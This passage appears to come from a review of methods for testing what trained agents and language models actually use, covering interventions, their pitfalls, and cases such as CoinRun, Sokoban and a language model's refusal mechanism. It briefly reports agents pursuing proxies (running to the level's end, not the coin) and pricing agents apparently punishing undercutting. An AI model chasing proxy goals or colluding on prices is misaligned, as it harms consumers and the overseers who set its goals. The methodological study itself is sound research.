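4. Separate the proxy from the real quantity in the environment, by moving the coin or swapping the contents of two columns. If the agent follows the proxy, the suspected rule is wrong. Researchers have to think of the proxy first and build an environment without it, which in chess can be impossible without changing much else on the board.

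5. Remove or alter one input and leave the environment as it is. If behaviour changes, the agent depends on that input, and a mere correlation can no longer explain the result. The test is cheap once the agent is trained, but it doesn't show what the agent computes from the input.

6. Edit the internal activity that represents the quantity. This can rule out that the information is present but unused. It requires access to the network, a guess about where the representation is, and control edits, preferably along directions fitted to scrambled labels.

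The order is only approximate. In the four-junction maze, for example, swapping the corridors showed whether the agent had stored their lengths or read them off the sign, which an internal edit could not show. The most convincing studies combine an environmental test with an internal one.

Researchers can mislead themselves by trying tests until one succeeds. To avoid this, Eftekharizadeh fixed the place to edit, the controls and the pass mark before looking at the final test data. Tracking statistics has the same problem, since a researcher who computes twenty of them at every checkpoint will probably find several that follow the reward.

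### What interventions leave open

Even a well-planned intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Lowe and colleagues warn against testing communication by setting all messages to zero after training. The agents may fail because they have never received a zero, even if the messages contained no useful information. Blurring the screen or strongly editing internal activity can cause the same problem. Weaker edits and realistic replacements reduce this risk but make real effects harder to detect.

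A network may also have several ways to do the same thing. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on language models in which researchers removed components and later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. They also describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both sides. This suggests that each side can restore the other. Seeing no effect after removing one component is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Removing components together is a better test, but there are soon too many combinations to try. For this reason, Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as showing only that use is "not established".

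The opposite error is to credit an edit's effect to the wrong quantity. Eftekharizadeh had language models answer questions that came with an expert's supposed opinion, then explain their answers. To test whether the explanation drew on that opinion, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This changed the output by 0.194, but copying activity from a run in which the expert favoured a different option changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the copying itself.

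Edits can also differ in size. Eftekharizadeh's edits remove or replace the part of the activity that lies along a chosen direction, and that part can be larger for some directions than others. One of the four models passed the controls on one measure, but the real edits and the control edits differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. Reporting the size of every edit takes little work and would reveal this problem elsewhere.

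Several explanations can fit the same results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that exhaustive searches of small networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. The paper recommends restricting the explanations if they are too flexible, for instance by using simpler probes, and using more targeted interventions if the network has several sufficient pathways.

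Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. They distinguish three levels of evidence, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

- Association: refusal can be predicted from the activity of a layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusals.
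- Intervention: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses the tested requests. This doesn't show that the researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the edit will work on new kinds of request.
- Counterfactual: for one particular request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse. Extending this to other requests requires a model of how the parts of the network interact.

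By this standard, many published claims are one level stronger than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which quantity they want to know, what they changed, and which explanations those changes cannot tell apart.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Statistic | Suggested reading | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database indexing | Selectivity ratio | The agent judges how selective columns are | Check what its input contains | It can't compute selectivity when it decides; whether it stored something similar is unknown |
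| Breakout | Saliency on a gap in the wall | The agent aims at tunnels | Move the gap | Saliency depended on location; nobody tested the aim |
| Chess | Weight of a concept in a regression on the value estimate | The network uses the concept | None on AlphaZero itself | Open |
| Hex | Probe accuracy for patterns such as the bridge | The agent uses the pattern | Boards where it must respond correctly to win | It passed, but a simpler rule could be enough |
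| CoinRun | Coins reached in ordinary levels | The agent seeks the coin | Move the coin | It generally ran to the end of the level |
| Pricing | Profit gain | The agents punish undercutting | Force one agent to cut its price | The rival cut its price too and the cut usually lost money, but most rivals also cut prices after a forced rise |
| Sokoban | Probe accuracy for future moves | The agent follows an internal plan | Edit the plan | It usually took the edited route |
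| Language models | Answer length | The model has learned to reflect | Train with a corrected objective | Answers grew less and accuracy was similar |

A strong correlation did not reliably show that an agent used the correlated quantity. In ordinary CoinRun levels, reaching the end always coincided with reaching the coin, yet the agents were not trying to reach the coin. In Sokoban, the probes were imperfect, but the agent did follow the plan they decoded. Whether the agent used the suspected quantity depended on whether training had ever separated it from its alternatives, which cannot be determined from the correlation.

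### What correlated statistics are good for

Statistics like these are easy to compute. The selectivity ratio requires only a list of the chosen indexes and some facts about the columns, while swapping the contents of columns would require training new agents. Running an intervention for every quantity at every checkpoint would be impractical, so researchers need some way to choose what to test.

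Correlations are useful for choosing which candidates to test. In the cheese mazes, a regression on six distances picked out three candidates, and tests on hand-edited mazes then gave good support to two of them. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a network's mechanisms can suggest hypotheses about the field it was trained on. If an indexing agent keeps avoiding a highly selective column, for example, an administrator might look for a reason and find that the column already has a default index.

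A statistic can also show that a behaviour is absent or rare, which may be enough to reject an explanation. In the study of shifts in reasoning, the models changed course too rarely for these shifts to explain most of their correct answers. Lowe and colleagues point out that a communicating agent cannot be listening if all the connections that carry messages into its network have zero weight.

A listener can rely on a speaker's messages even when its actions show no correlation with them. Lowe and colleagues describe a speaker that always announces its action truthfully and a listener that always chooses the best response. The payoffs are random, so the best response to the same message varies between games, and over many games the correlation is zero. To detect the listener's reliance on the messages, researchers have to compare its responses to different messages under the same payoffs.

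A correlation can be enough for prediction if conditions stay the same. Someone can predict how often a CoinRun agent will reach the coin in new levels from the same generator without knowing whether the agent is pursuing the coin. Joshi and colleagues describe a growing preference for this approach, in which researchers work with measurable proxies instead of trying to explain what happens inside a model. They regard causal analysis as a complement that can specify when success with a proxy should carry over to new conditions.

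However, this defence applies to correlations across many separate episodes or training runs. A correlation between two curves from one run may not last to the end of that run. When Welborn and colleagues trained their indexing agents for longer, the selectivity ratio kept rising, but the reward hardly changed.
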